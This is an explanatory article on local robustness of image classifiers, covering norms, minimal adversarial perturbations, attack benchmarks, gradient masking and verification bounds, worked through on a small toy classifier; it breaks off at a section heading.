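# Local invariance of image classifiers: checking that outputs stay stable under small input changes, and what the top-k criterion changes

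## What it means for a classifier to be locally invariant

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". It is locally invariant at a given picture if no sufficiently small change to that picture alters the label. Most papers call this property local robustness.

Researchers became interested in local invariance after finding that trained classifiers often lacked it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks built for stability, trace the subject to two groups. Biggio and co-workers showed in 2013 that a small malicious change to an input could make a trained classifier misclassify it. Szegedy and co-workers independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named such inputs adversarial examples. The altered picture can look identical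 to the original and still get a different label.

The word "robustness" is also used much more broadly. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) quotes international standards that define it as the degree to which an AI system can maintain its performance under any circumstances, including blur, rain, geometric distortion and unfamiliar data. Local invariance is narrow enough that one can write it as a formula and try to prove it.

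### Pictures as points, and distances between them

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the common test set CIFAR-10, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The list is a vector x, a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

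The network f turns the input x into one raw score per class, called a logit and written f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. The prediction F(x) is the class with the highest logit. The margin of one class over another is the first class's logit minus the second's.

A "small change" needs a measure of size. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, list the usual ones, three of which matter here:

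- The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the square root.
- The l0 norm is the count of numbers that change at all, however much they change.

(The last is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change leaves the count unchanged. The count does satisfy the triangle inequality, although Huang and colleagues say it does not.) The epsilon-ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x in the chosen norm.

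A common l∞ limit is 8/255, which lets all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change, each by at most 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. A common l2 limit is 0.5, which applies to the combined change across all the numbers. An attacker could change a single number by half its range, or change every number in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 steps. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same limit spread evenly allows a change of only about a third of a step per number, so an l2 distance means little without the size of the image.

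Which changes count as large also depends on the norm. Turning one black pixel white has an l2 length of 1.73, almost the same as the 1.74 for shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which looks like a faint haze over the whole picture. Work on l0 changes studies the first kind, where only a few pixels change. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light in which turning one pixel green makes the network classify the light as green.

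### The definition

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give the definition in its standard form. A classifier F is locally invariant at x, with radius ε, if for every input x′

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε  implies  F(x′) = F(x).

Local invariance is hard to check because it must hold for every input in the ball, which contains far more inputs than anyone could try. Testing a random selection is misleading. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, sampled points at random from the balls around their images and found that 100% of them met one stability condition and over 98% met another. But the verification program Marabou could confirm that a normally trained network for pictures of clothing gave the correct label throughout the ball for only 1.5% of the images. A single violation breaks the property,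 and violations are rare enough in a ball of so many dimensions that random sampling can miss them.

A classifier small enough to draw makes the definition concrete. Let the input be two numbers (u, v), free to take any value, and let there be three classes with these logits:

- t = 0
- a = −3 − u
- b = −4 − v

The input of interest is the origin, (0, 0), and its correct label is t. The logits there are 0 for t, −3 for a and −4 for b, so the classifier predicts t, with margins of 3 over a and 4 over b.

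Class a overtakes t when −3 − u rises above 0, that is, when u falls below −3. On a sheet of graph paper this boundary is a vertical line three units to the left of the origin. Class b overtakes t when v falls below −4, and that boundary is a horizontal line four units below the origin. The classifier predicts t everywhere to the right of the first line and above the second. Now let a circle grow outwards from the origin. It touches the vertical line first, at the point (−3, 0), when its radius reaches 3. The prediction at the origin is therefore invariant up to an l2 distance of 3. (At exactly 3 the circle contains one point where t and a tie, and the answer depends on how the program breaks ties.)

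In the l∞ norm the ball is a square, which also reaches the vertical line at 3. In the l0 norm there is hardly any invariance, because a large enough change to u alone flips the label.

With only two inputs and straight boundaries, one can read the radius off a drawing. In a real network, the boundary is folded and has thousands of dimensions, and finding the nearest label change is a research problem. The margin is also a poor guide to the radius. Brau and colleagues plot one CIFAR-10 image for which an ordinary network has a seemingly comfortable margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that distance, spread evenly over the image, is a third of one brightness step per number. For a network built so that its outputs change slowly, they could guarantee the label on the same image out to about 0.24.

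### Several demands under one name

Definitions of local robustness differ between papers. Casadio and colleagues compared the definitions behind the main training methods, and Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, studied how hard most of them are to decide. The table compares the main definitions, where y is the correct label and the last column is for the small classifier at the origin, in the l2 norm.

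| Demand | Condition on every x′ within ε of x | Holds at the origin for |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged prediction | F(x′) = F(x) | ε below 3 |
| Correct prediction | F(x′) = y | ε below 3 |
| Bounded change of scores | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ | ε up to δ |
| Lipschitz form | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ | every ε, if L is at least 1 |
| Minimum score for y | probability of y above 0.52 | ε below about 2.9 |

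The first two agree here only because the classifier is correct at the origin. Authors easily switch between them. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define local robustness with the correct label, then a few lines later define the largest safe radius with the predicted one. Huang and colleagues avoid the difference because their definition of an adversarial example starts from an image that the network and a human label the same way.

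*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three cases: the prediction changes, the prediction differs from the correct label of the original image, or the prediction is wrong for the altered image. The three coincide when the classifier labels the original image correctly and the true label does not change inside the ball. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that the second has a practical advantage, because testing for it requires only the true label of the original image. Testing for the third would also require a true label for every altered image.

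The next two rows of the table concern the scores and ignore the label. Casadio and colleagues call the first standard robustness, which allows the output to move by at most δ. The Lipschitz form is stricter because it limits the output's movement in proportion to the distance the input moves. If it holds with constant L, the scores can move by at most εL anywhere in the ball, so standard robustness holds with δ = εL. Standard robustness does not guarantee a small L. A network whose scores jump by 1 within a distance of 0.01 and then stay flat satisfies δ = 1, but it needs an L of at least 100. Casadio and colleagues also observe that a model can meet the standard bound and fail the Lipschitz one for every L. This cannot happen with the usual feed-forward layers because, as Brau and colleagues note, networks made of them always have some finite L, though it may be enormous.

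When people call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that its logits are Lipschitz functions of the input. The predicted label can't be, because it jumps from one class to another at a boundary and Lipschitz functions are continuous.

Neither score condition amounts to invariance by itself. In the small classifier, the logits of a and b change at the same rate as u and v, so the Lipschitz form holds with L = 1 at every distance, including distances at which the label has flipped. Conversely, multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves every prediction and the radius of 3 unchanged but raises L to 100. A bound on the scores constrains the label only when combined with the margin, and many proof methods consist of combining the two. A network that outputs a steering command has no label to preserve, so only the score conditions apply. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025)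 uses both conditions and likewise treats the Lipschitz form as the stricter one.

The last row gives a condition that is easier to use in training. Picking the highest logit is not differentiable, so "the label stays correct" cannot go directly into the quantity that training minimises, but "the probability of the correct class stays above η" can. The probabilities come from the softmax function, which rescales the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. Casadio and colleagues call this condition strong classification robustness, and warn that it implies a correct label only if η exceeds one half. For example, at (−3.2, 0) the small classifier gives class t a probability of about 0.45, which would pass a threshold of 0.4, but it gives class a about 0.54 and so outputs a. With η at 0.52, the condition fails slightly before the label changes.

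These conditions gave very different results when Marabou checked Casadio's small, two-layer networks. For the network trained towards the Lipschitz condition on clothing pictures, Marabou confirmed the bounded-change condition on 100% of the test images, the correct label throughout the ball on 34%, and the Lipschitz condition itself on none. On traffic signs the three figures were 97%, 4.5% and 0%. All these results depend on the δ and L that the team chose. The clothing network can accurately be described as robust on 100% of images or on 34%, so a robustness figure is unclear unless its definition is given.

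### Stable and wrong

If the true label of the origin were a, the classifier would still predict t at every point within distance 3. The prediction would still be invariant, but it would be wrong at all of those points. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) notes that much of the literature measures robustness by whether the prediction changes, which allows the original prediction to be wrong. Brau and colleagues make the same point about certificates, which are proofs that the label holds within a stated distance. A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong model only gets a guarantee that it will stay confidently wrong nearby. To certify correctness, a verifier would need the true label of each new image, and a source of those labels would make the classifier unnecessary.

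On a test set, though, the true labels are known, so researchers can calculate the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and for which they can also prove invariance at a chosen ε. Leino and colleagues call this share verified-robust accuracy, or VRA; Brau and colleagues call it certified robust accuracy. Four test points for the small classifier, with ε = 1 in the l2 norm, show how it differs from both accuracy and the share of images with provable invariance.

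| Input | True label | Prediction | Distance to nearest boundary | Right? | Invariant at ε = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | t | t | 3 | yes | yes |
| (−2.5, 0) | t | t | 0.5 | yes | no |
| (1, 1) | a | t | 4 | no | yes |
| (−5, 0) | a | a | 2 | yes | yes |

Accuracy and the share of invariant predictions are both 75%, but only two of the four points are both correct and invariant, so VRA is 50%. VRA requires both conditions because a classifier that gave every image the same label would be invariant everywhere but have poor accuracy.

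The proofs miss nothing in this example because the boundaries are visible. For a real network, some predictions are invariant although no available method can prove it, so VRA gives a lower bound on the true figure, provided that the proofs are sound. Flaws in the code can break this condition. Leino and colleagues reported a VRA of 63% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at an l2 radius of 1.58. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues later found exploitable flaws in the reference code for this method. In one of the Tobler team's demonstrations, the code certified a model on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at the same radius, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. This does not refute the 63% figure, but it is a reason to treat it with some care.

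### Why the property is local

Global invariance extends the requirement from one image to all of them, so that any two inputs within ε of each other must receive the same label. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) define this property in *CAMUS* but set it aside as intractable to verify. Over the whole input space, every classifier that uses more than one label violates it.

A classifier that assigns more than one label cannot be locally invariant everywhere, however small ε is. Any two images with different labels can be joined by a straight line, blending the pixels in steps no longer than ε. If local invariance held everywhere, no step could change the label, and the two images would have the same label. Their labels differ, so at least one step must violate local invariance. In the small classifier, for example, (−2.9, 0) gets the label t and (−3.1, 0) gets the label a, and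 they are 0.2 apart.

Most of the blends along such a walk are not pictures of anything. If global invariance were required only on meaningful images, the walk might be impossible, and a useful classifier could in principle satisfy the requirement. That would first require a definition of which arrays of pixels are meaningful, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues remark that few of them make sense and that nobody can describe which ones.

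Wurm mentions a formal loophole in which two classes tie exactly over a strip of width ε between their regions. Either label then counts as the prediction inside the strip, so no two nearby points have to receive different labels. He adds that training does not produce such strips in ordinary networks.

Leino and colleagues create the strip deliberately by adding an output that means "no answer". Their global condition is that any two inputs within ε of each other either get the same label or include at least one on which the classifier abstains. Any classifier can satisfy this if it gives a label only where a verifier has certified invariance at radius ε/2. If two inputs within ε of each other both get labels, the point halfway between them lies in both certified balls, so both labels match the one the original classifier gives at that midpoint. For the small classifier with ε = 2, this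 means abstaining within distance 1 of every boundary. Between t and a, it abstains from u = −4 to u = −2, and the origin keeps its label.

A classifier that abstains on every input also satisfies the condition, so we again have to count correct answers. The rejection rate is the share of inputs on which the system abstains because it cannot certify an output.

### Top-k accuracy

The discussion so far concerns only the highest logit. For some tasks that is a harsh standard even on unperturbed images. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, and many of its pictures show several objects although only one label counts as correct. Most users would not mind if a classifier ranked the wrong breed of terrier just above the right one. Researchers therefore often report top-k accuracy, which counts an answer as right if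 the correct label is among the k classes with the highest logits. On ImageNet, k is commonly 5.

At the origin of the small classifier, the two highest-scoring classes are t and a. If the true label there were a, the prediction would be wrong under top-1 accuracy but right under top-2 accuracy. If the label were b, it would be wrong under both. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) modeled a looser kind of invariance on this looser measure of accuracy, and found that the most obvious way to do this does not relax the original requirement at all.

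## The smallest perturbation that changes the label

Local invariance is a yes-or-no property at a chosen radius. To see how much a looser criterion gains, one first needs a measurement of the ordinary one, and the natural choice is the length of the shortest change that alters the label. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, define the minimal adversarial perturbation of an image x with correct label y as the δ that solves

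minimise ‖δ‖  subject to  F(x + δ) ≠ y.

D(x) denotes the length of the solution. If the classifier already gets the image wrong, the solution is no change, so D(x) = 0. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, instead measure the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, so a misclassified image can also have a large distance.

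For a correctly labelled image, the classifier is invariant at radius ε exactly when D(x) is greater than ε. If D(x) is at most ε, the ball contains a point with another label, so invariance fails. Conversely, if invariance fails, the ball contains such a point, and the perturbation leading to it has length at most ε, so D(x) is at most ε as well. One number therefore settles the question at every radius. (Fawzi and colleagues count a tie at the boundary as a label change.)

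### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Suppose that every logit is a linear function of the input, fⱼ(x) = wⱼ · x + bⱼ, and that the classifier predicts class c. Let mⱼ(x) be the margin of c over a rival j. Moving the input by δ changes this margin by (w_c − wⱼ) · δ, and the rival catches up once the margin has fallen by mⱼ(x). A move of fixed l2 length lowers the margin most when it points directly against w_c − wⱼ, and it then lowers the margin by ‖w_c − wⱼ‖₂ per unit of distance. (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) The shortest move to the boundary with j therefore has length

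Dⱼ(x) = mⱼ(x) / ‖w_c − wⱼ‖₂,

and D(x) is the smallest of these over all rivals. The vector w_c − wⱼ is the gradient of the margin, or the difference between the gradients of the two logits.

In the small classifier, the margin of t over a is 3 + u. At the origin, this margin is 3 and its gradient is (1, 0), which has length 1, so the distance to the boundary is 3/1 = 3. The margin over b is 4 + v, which gives a distance of 4/1 = 4. The smaller distance, 3, is the radius at which the growing circle first touched a boundary. Rescaling the logits doesn't change this radius because the margin and its gradient grow by the same factor. In the l∞ norm, the same derivation gives a denominator equal to the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_c − wⱼ, because every input number can move by the full amount at once.

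A classifier can have perfect accuracy even if tiny perturbations change its labels. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with small square images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. They add a small amount a to every pixel of the vertical images and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A linear classifier that only adds up the pixels then separates the two classes without error. Its margin is a√n for n pixels and its gradient has length 1, so with 25 pixels and a = 0.01, the distance to the decision boundary is 0.05. Darkening every pixel of a vertical image by 0.01 therefore changes the label to "horizontal", although the line is still vertical. No linear classifier with perfect accuracy has a larger distance on this task.

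They also prove that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to the worst-case change, by a factor proportional to √n, where n is the number of input dimensions. A random direction in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so only a small part of its length affects the classifier's output. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so √n is about 55. This helps explain why almost all of the random samples drawn by Casadio and colleagues passed their stability tests.

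### Searching in a deep network

The logits of a deep network are nonlinear functions of the input, so the gradient differs from point to point and the formula holds only approximately. Wang and colleagues note that finding the exact minimum is often NP-complete for neural networks, so no known method is fast on all of them. In practice, researchers use gradients to search for a small perturbation that changes the label. This search is called an attack, even when its purpose is only measurement.

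DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, applies the linear formula repeatedly:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current point, and treat the network as if it were linear.
2. Compute the distance Dⱼ to each rival's estimated boundary and pick the nearest.
3. Move straight to that boundary.
4. If the label has not changed, start again from the new point. If it has, stop, and lengthen the whole move slightly (usually by 2%) so that it clears the boundary.

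On the small classifier, DeepFool's first move lands on the boundary. Changing the logit of a to −3 − u − 0.05u² makes it repeat the step. Class a then overtakes t at u = −3.675, but the first move only reaches u = −3, where t still leads by 0.45. The second move reaches −3.643 and the third −3.675. With the extra 2%, the reported distance is about 3.75.

If the logit bends the other way, to −3 − u + 0.05u², the label already changes at u = −2.65. DeepFool's first move again goes to u = −3, where the label is a, so it stops. It returns a perturbation of size 3.06, about 15% larger than necessary, because it doesn't shorten a perturbation that has already changed the label.

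Carlini and Wagner (2017) turned the condition on the label into a penalty. Their l2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(margin at x + δ, 0),

where the margin is that of the correct label over its strongest rival and c is a positive constant. Unlike the label itself, this quantity has a useful gradient, so a standard optimiser can reduce it step by step. The right value of c is unknown. If it is too small, the optimiser keeps the perturbation short and leaves the label alone. The attack therefore raises c after a failure, lowers it after a success, and keeps the shortest successful perturbation. It also rewrites the pixels in terms of another variable that cannot take them outside their permitted range.

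If only u changes in the small classifier, the quantity to minimize is u² + c · max(3 + u, 0). The minimum is at u = −1 when c = 2, where the label is still t, and at u = −3, on the boundary, when c is 6 or more. On real networks, the repeated runs take a lot of computation. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found in *AttackBench* that most implementations take 10,000 steps by default, over several runs to find c.

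Later attacks avoid this constant. FAB, by Croce and Hein (2020), linearises the boundary as DeepFool does, but it keeps pulling the point back towards the original image and continues searching after the first success. Another family adjusts a radius during the search. APGDmin, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Adversarial Frontiers*, starts with a radius estimated from the linear formula, takes a gradient step to make the label change, and moves the result back into the ball of the current radius if it falls outside. The radius shrinks towards the length of the best perturbation so far after a success and grows after a failure. The steps become smaller as the search goes on, and at set checkpoints the search restarts from the best adversarial example found so far.

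### How far the searches overshoot

A successful search finds a perturbation that changes the label, so D(x) is at most the length of that perturbation and may be much smaller. A failed search gives no information about D(x), because the optimiser may have got stuck, run out of steps or contained a bug. Attacks therefore give only upper bounds on D(x), and the next section covers proofs that give lower bounds.

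An attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and this matters even when comparing two models. Scionis and colleagues suggest running a quick attack on a new model and rejecting the model if it already looks weaker than an established one does under a slower, more thorough attack. More computation can only make the new model look worse. But the established model's figure is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new model's. This shortcut therefore relies on the slower attack coming close to the true minimum.

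On small networks, one can check how close an attack came to finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* and a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), describe a method based on Reluplex, a program that can decide whether a ball around an input contains an adversarial example. The method reduces the ball's radius until Reluplex proves that no adversarial example remains, so the last one found is the closest to the input. According to the review, this is slow and does not scale to large networks.

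In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues tested ten MNIST images on two networks, one of them trained on adversarial examples. They targeted each image's nine wrong labels, giving 90 cases per network and norm. For each case they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, then used Reluplex to search for a smaller perturbation. Some Reluplex runs timed out. In the l∞ runs that finished, the attack's perturbations were on average about a tenth larger than the minimum. Adversarial training increased the true minimum by a factor of about 4.2. Because these distances are exact, a weak attack cannot explain the increase.

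Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact calculation two to three orders of magnitude faster. A ReLU, the usual unit in these networks, either passes its input on or outputs zero. They wrote this choice as a variable that is 0 or 1 and everything else as linear constraints, which a standard solver can handle. For one MNIST network, they determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within an l∞ radius of 0.1, and found that 4.38% did. A strong gradient attack had found adversarial examples for slightly fewer images. Good attacks of the time therefore came fairly close to the exact answer on these small networks, but this does not show how they perform on networks for which nobody can calculate it.

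For larger networks, benchmarks compare attacks against the smallest perturbation found rather than the true minimum. Cinà, Rony and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image, and recorded the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. They then scored each attack by how close it came to these pooled best results over a range of perturbation sizes. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the pooled best on every image, but the true minimum may be smaller.

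For l2 distances on CIFAR-10, the best attacks scored 92.9%, while one version of DeepFool scored 40.6%. Scores also depended heavily on the software. On l1 distances, the attack APGD scored 90.9% in one library and about 26% in another. The second library used five random starts instead of one, so the attack ran out of its allowance early. On ImageNet, the same attack's l2 score was 36.2% in its original code and 95.9% in a library that used a different loss function. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that a model tested with the wrong version can easily look safe.

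The 2026 benchmark by Scionis and colleagues combines attacks, since different ones succeed on different images. They chose combinations using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, comparing them mainly with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard test. At AutoAttack's usual l2 limits, their combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models, even with only 4,000 passes. On one ImageNet model, at a distance of 3, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified, and the combination with 12,000 passes left 15.5%. Nearly a quarter of the images that AutoAttack left correctly classified therefore had an adversarial example within that distance.

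Under l∞, the norm for which researchers have tuned attacks the longest, the new combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 percentage points on average. Over whole ranges of distances, the combination did better on 10 of the 13. This comparison is less direct because AutoAttack tests one radius at a time, so the team interpolated linearly between ten radii to get AutoAttack's curve.

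### Hidden gradients

All of these attacks use the gradient to find which way the label changes. A network can have misleading gradients while its boundaries stay about as close as before. Suppose the small classifier rounds u and v to the nearest tenth before it computes the logits. The logits are then piecewise constant, so their gradient is zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist. DeepFool would have to divide by zero, and the Carlini–Wagner optimiser gets no direction to move in. But the label still changes at about u = −3.05, only 0.05 farther away than before.

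Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that this was common in published defences. They examined nine defences from one leading conference that year, and seven relied on hidden gradients. With attacks designed to get around the hidden gradients, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

One of the CIFAR-10 models in AttackBench uses a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the model's outputs jump as the input changes. The name is unrelated to top-k predictions. The table compares l2 scores on this model with those on an undefended one.

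| Attack | Score, undefended model | Score, model with hidden gradients | Images on which it changed the label of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (Foolbox version) | 67.2% | 0.9% | 100% |
| FAB (original code) | 96.8% | 1.4% | 93.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner (AdvLib version) | 96.0% | 79.0% | 94.8% |
| APGD (AdvLib version) | 96.8% | 95.8% | 100% |

DeepFool changed the label on every image, but only with very large perturbations. Tested with DeepFool alone, this model would have seemed robust at distances where the stronger attacks reduced its accuracy to almost zero. This is probably because DeepFool and FAB calculate their step lengths from the size of the gradient, which is unreliable here, while APGD normalises the gradient and sets its step length separately.

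This case also shows the limits of a common safety check, which DeepFool passed. An attack that can change an image by any amount should succeed on every image, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues treat anything less as a sign that someone has applied it incorrectly. Their scores also need some care, because their tables give 66.2% on the undefended model to a faulty version of APGD that computed no gradients and changed hardly any labels. By their definition, an attack that changes no labels should score 0%.

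Stronger gradient attacks do not entirely remove the problem. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not faithfully test defences that hide gradients or contain steps without a gradient, because every attack in their pool uses gradients. Attacks that use only the model's outputs can help, and adding them would be simple in principle, because the method only requires each attack to provide a distance for each image.

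### Estimating the distance by sampling

Some researchers have tried to estimate the distance without looking for an adversarial example. The best-known attempt is the CLEVER score, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). It starts from the linear formula. If the gradient of a margin is never longer than L in a ball, the margin cannot fall faster than L per unit of distance, so the label stays the same up to a distance of margin/L within that ball. This distance would be a lower bound, but calculating it requires the largest gradient in the ball.

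CLEVER estimates L from samples. It draws many batches of random points from the ball, computes the length of the gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value in each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory to these maxima and uses the distribution's upper end as L. For each rival, it divides the margin by L. The score is the smallest result, capped at the radius of the ball. On the small classifier, every sampled gradient has length 1, and the score is exactly 3.

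Goodfellow (2018) objected, in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound. For example, in the version of the small classifier that rounds its inputs, every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimate of L is zero and the score rises to its cap, the radius of the sampled ball. With a radius of 5, the score is 5, although the label changes at about 3.05. In a reply, the score's developers proposed replacing such steps with smooth stand-ins when computing gradients, which works if the tester knows which step hides the gradient. This does not address the broader objection that even in a smooth network, a steep region may be too small for random points to hit, leaving the fitted distribution with no data from it. CLEVER is useful for comparing similar networks, but it cannot certify any of them without a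 limit on how small such regions can be.

### From single images to a whole test set

A test set gives thousands of distances, which papers usually summarize in one number. Fawzi and colleagues use the average, and note that the margin of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, is traditionally the smallest distance over all the training points. Other papers, according to AttackBench, use the median, the distance at which an attack has succeeded on half the images. Most current benchmarks instead report robust accuracy, the share of images that are correctly classified and have a distance greater than a chosen radius ε.

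The four test points from the previous section had distances to the nearest boundary of 3, 0.5, 4 and 2, and the classifier was wrong about the third. Fawzi and colleagues ignore the true labels, so their average is 2.375. Wang, Liu and colleagues set the distance of a misclassified point to 0, which reduces the average to 1.375. A stable error therefore raises the first average but lowers the second. Robust accuracy at ε = 1 is 50%, the same as the VRA, because the distances in this example are exact. For a real network, an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and VRA is a lower bound.

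Suppose a second classifier labels all four points correctly, each with a distance of 1.2. Its average distance is then 1.2, worse than the first classifier's 1.375. Its robust accuracy is 100% at ε = 1, against 50% for the first, but at ε = 1.5 it falls to 0% while the first still has 50%. You can't tell from the average how unevenly the distances are spread, or from robust accuracy at one radius how close the surviving images are to failing.

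Such reversals happen with real models. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy at ten l2 radii, and 17 moved at least five places. All ten ImageNet models they ranked under l∞ moved at least two. The researchers recommend plotting robust accuracy against ε, and they rank models by the area under that curve, as a share of the area the pool would achieve with the best model chosen for each image. This avoids choosing a radius, but the area under the curve is the average distance with errors counted as 0. (For the first small classifier it is 1.375.) The ranking therefore has the same weakness as any average, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show whether a model is stronger against small changes or large ones.

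A good result in one norm does not always carry over to another. Of 20 CIFAR-10 models, the one that ranked first under l∞, the norm used in its training, ranked sixteenth under l2.

A single figure for a whole test set can also hide differences between groups of images. Dooley (2022), in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, describes how some classes in a dataset may be systematically easier to attack than others. For example, pictures of Black people's faces may be easier to attack than those of people of other races, across many different models. Comparing average distances by group can reveal such a gap, but only if the attack works equally well on each group. A search that overshoots more on one group would produce a gap by itself.

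## Proving that no small change alters the label

Because failed attacks prove nothing, showing that a label is safe requires an argument that covers the whole ball at once. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, write the task as a query with three parts: a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. For local invariance, the input condition is that x′ lies within ε of x. The output condition is that the predicted class c keeps its lead over every rival j:

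f_c(x′) − fⱼ(x′) > 0  for every x′ in the ball.

The proof therefore depends on how low each margin can fall. For a linear classifier, the formula in the last section gives this minimum. In a deep network, the margin bends in so many places that its exact minimum is hard to find. Most verifiers, the programs that attempt such proofs, instead compute a lower bound on the minimum. If that bound is positive, so is the minimum, and rival j cannot win anywhere in the ball.

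### Interval bounds

To show how this works, the small classifier needs a hidden layer. Let four ReLUs, which turn negative inputs into zero, compute

- p = ReLU(u + v)
- q = ReLU(−u − v)
- r = ReLU(u − v)
- s = ReLU(v − u)

The output layer then computes the logits:

- t = 0
- a = −3 − ½(p − q + r − s)
- b = −4 − ½(p − q − r + s)

This is the same classifier written in a more complicated way. For every input, p − q equals u + v and r − s equals u − v, so the logits are still −3 − u and −4 − v. The nearest label change is still at an l∞ distance of 3 from the origin. A verifier that works layer by layer doesn't make this simplification, so it can lose accuracy.

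The simplest method replaces every number with a range and carries the ranges forward. Take ε = 1.6. Both u and v lie between −1.6 and 1.6, so the input of each ReLU lies between −3.2 and 3.2, and its output between 0 and 3.2. The margin of t over a is 3 + ½(p − q + r − s). It is lowest when p and r are 0 and q and s are 3.2:

3 + ½(0 − 3.2 + 0 − 3.2) = −0.2.

The bound is negative, so the proof fails, although the true minimum is 1.4. The calculation combined q = 3.2 with s = 3.2, which no single input can produce, because the first requires v = −1.6 and the second requires v = +1.6. Separate ranges for q and s do not capture that both depend on the same v. For a general ε the bound is 3 − 2ε, so intervals certify the label only up to a distance of 1.5, half the true distance. In a deep network, such losses of precision build up from layer to layer.

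### Linear bounds

A tighter method encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so that its bounds still depend on u and v. For inputs z between −3.2 and 3.2, a ReLU never rises above the line ½z + 1.6, which joins its two end points, and never falls below zero. Therefore

q ≤ ½(−u − v) + 1.6  and  s ≤ ½(v − u) + 1.6.

Adding these cancels v and leaves q + s ≤ 3.2 − u. Since p and r are at least zero, the margin is at least 3 − ½(3.2 − u), or 1.4 + ½u. Since u is at least −1.6, the margin is at least 0.6, which proves that the label cannot change. Intervals failed to prove this. For a general ε the bound is 3 − 1.5ε, which certifies the label up to a distance of 2.

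Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below a ReLU with an undecided sign, so we could have chosen a lower line other than zero. If we had used slope 1 for p and r, the bound would have been 1.4 + 1.5u, which drops to −1. The best slope differs from unit to unit and from margin to margin, so some verifiers search for it with gradient methods.

*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for deeper networks. The verifier needs a hidden unit's range before it can bound the unit's output with lines, so it starts at the first layer. At each later layer, it substitutes the lines of the earlier layers back until only the input remains. The result is a linear function A·x + B. As with a linear classifier, its minimum over a ball of radius ε is the value at the centre minus ε times the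 size of A, which for an l∞ ball is the sum of the absolute values of A's entries.

Comparing the final logits' ranges separately can also add looseness. In a toy network that Xiao and colleagues work through by hand, the correct logit lies between −1 and 4.49 and its rival between −2.99 and 2.5. The ranges overlap, so they cannot certify the ball. But the −1 and the 2.5 may occur at different inputs, so the correct logit could still be larger at every input in the ball. Bounding the difference between the two logits directly usually gives a tighter result, because terms the logits share cancel.

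### Splitting the undecided neurons

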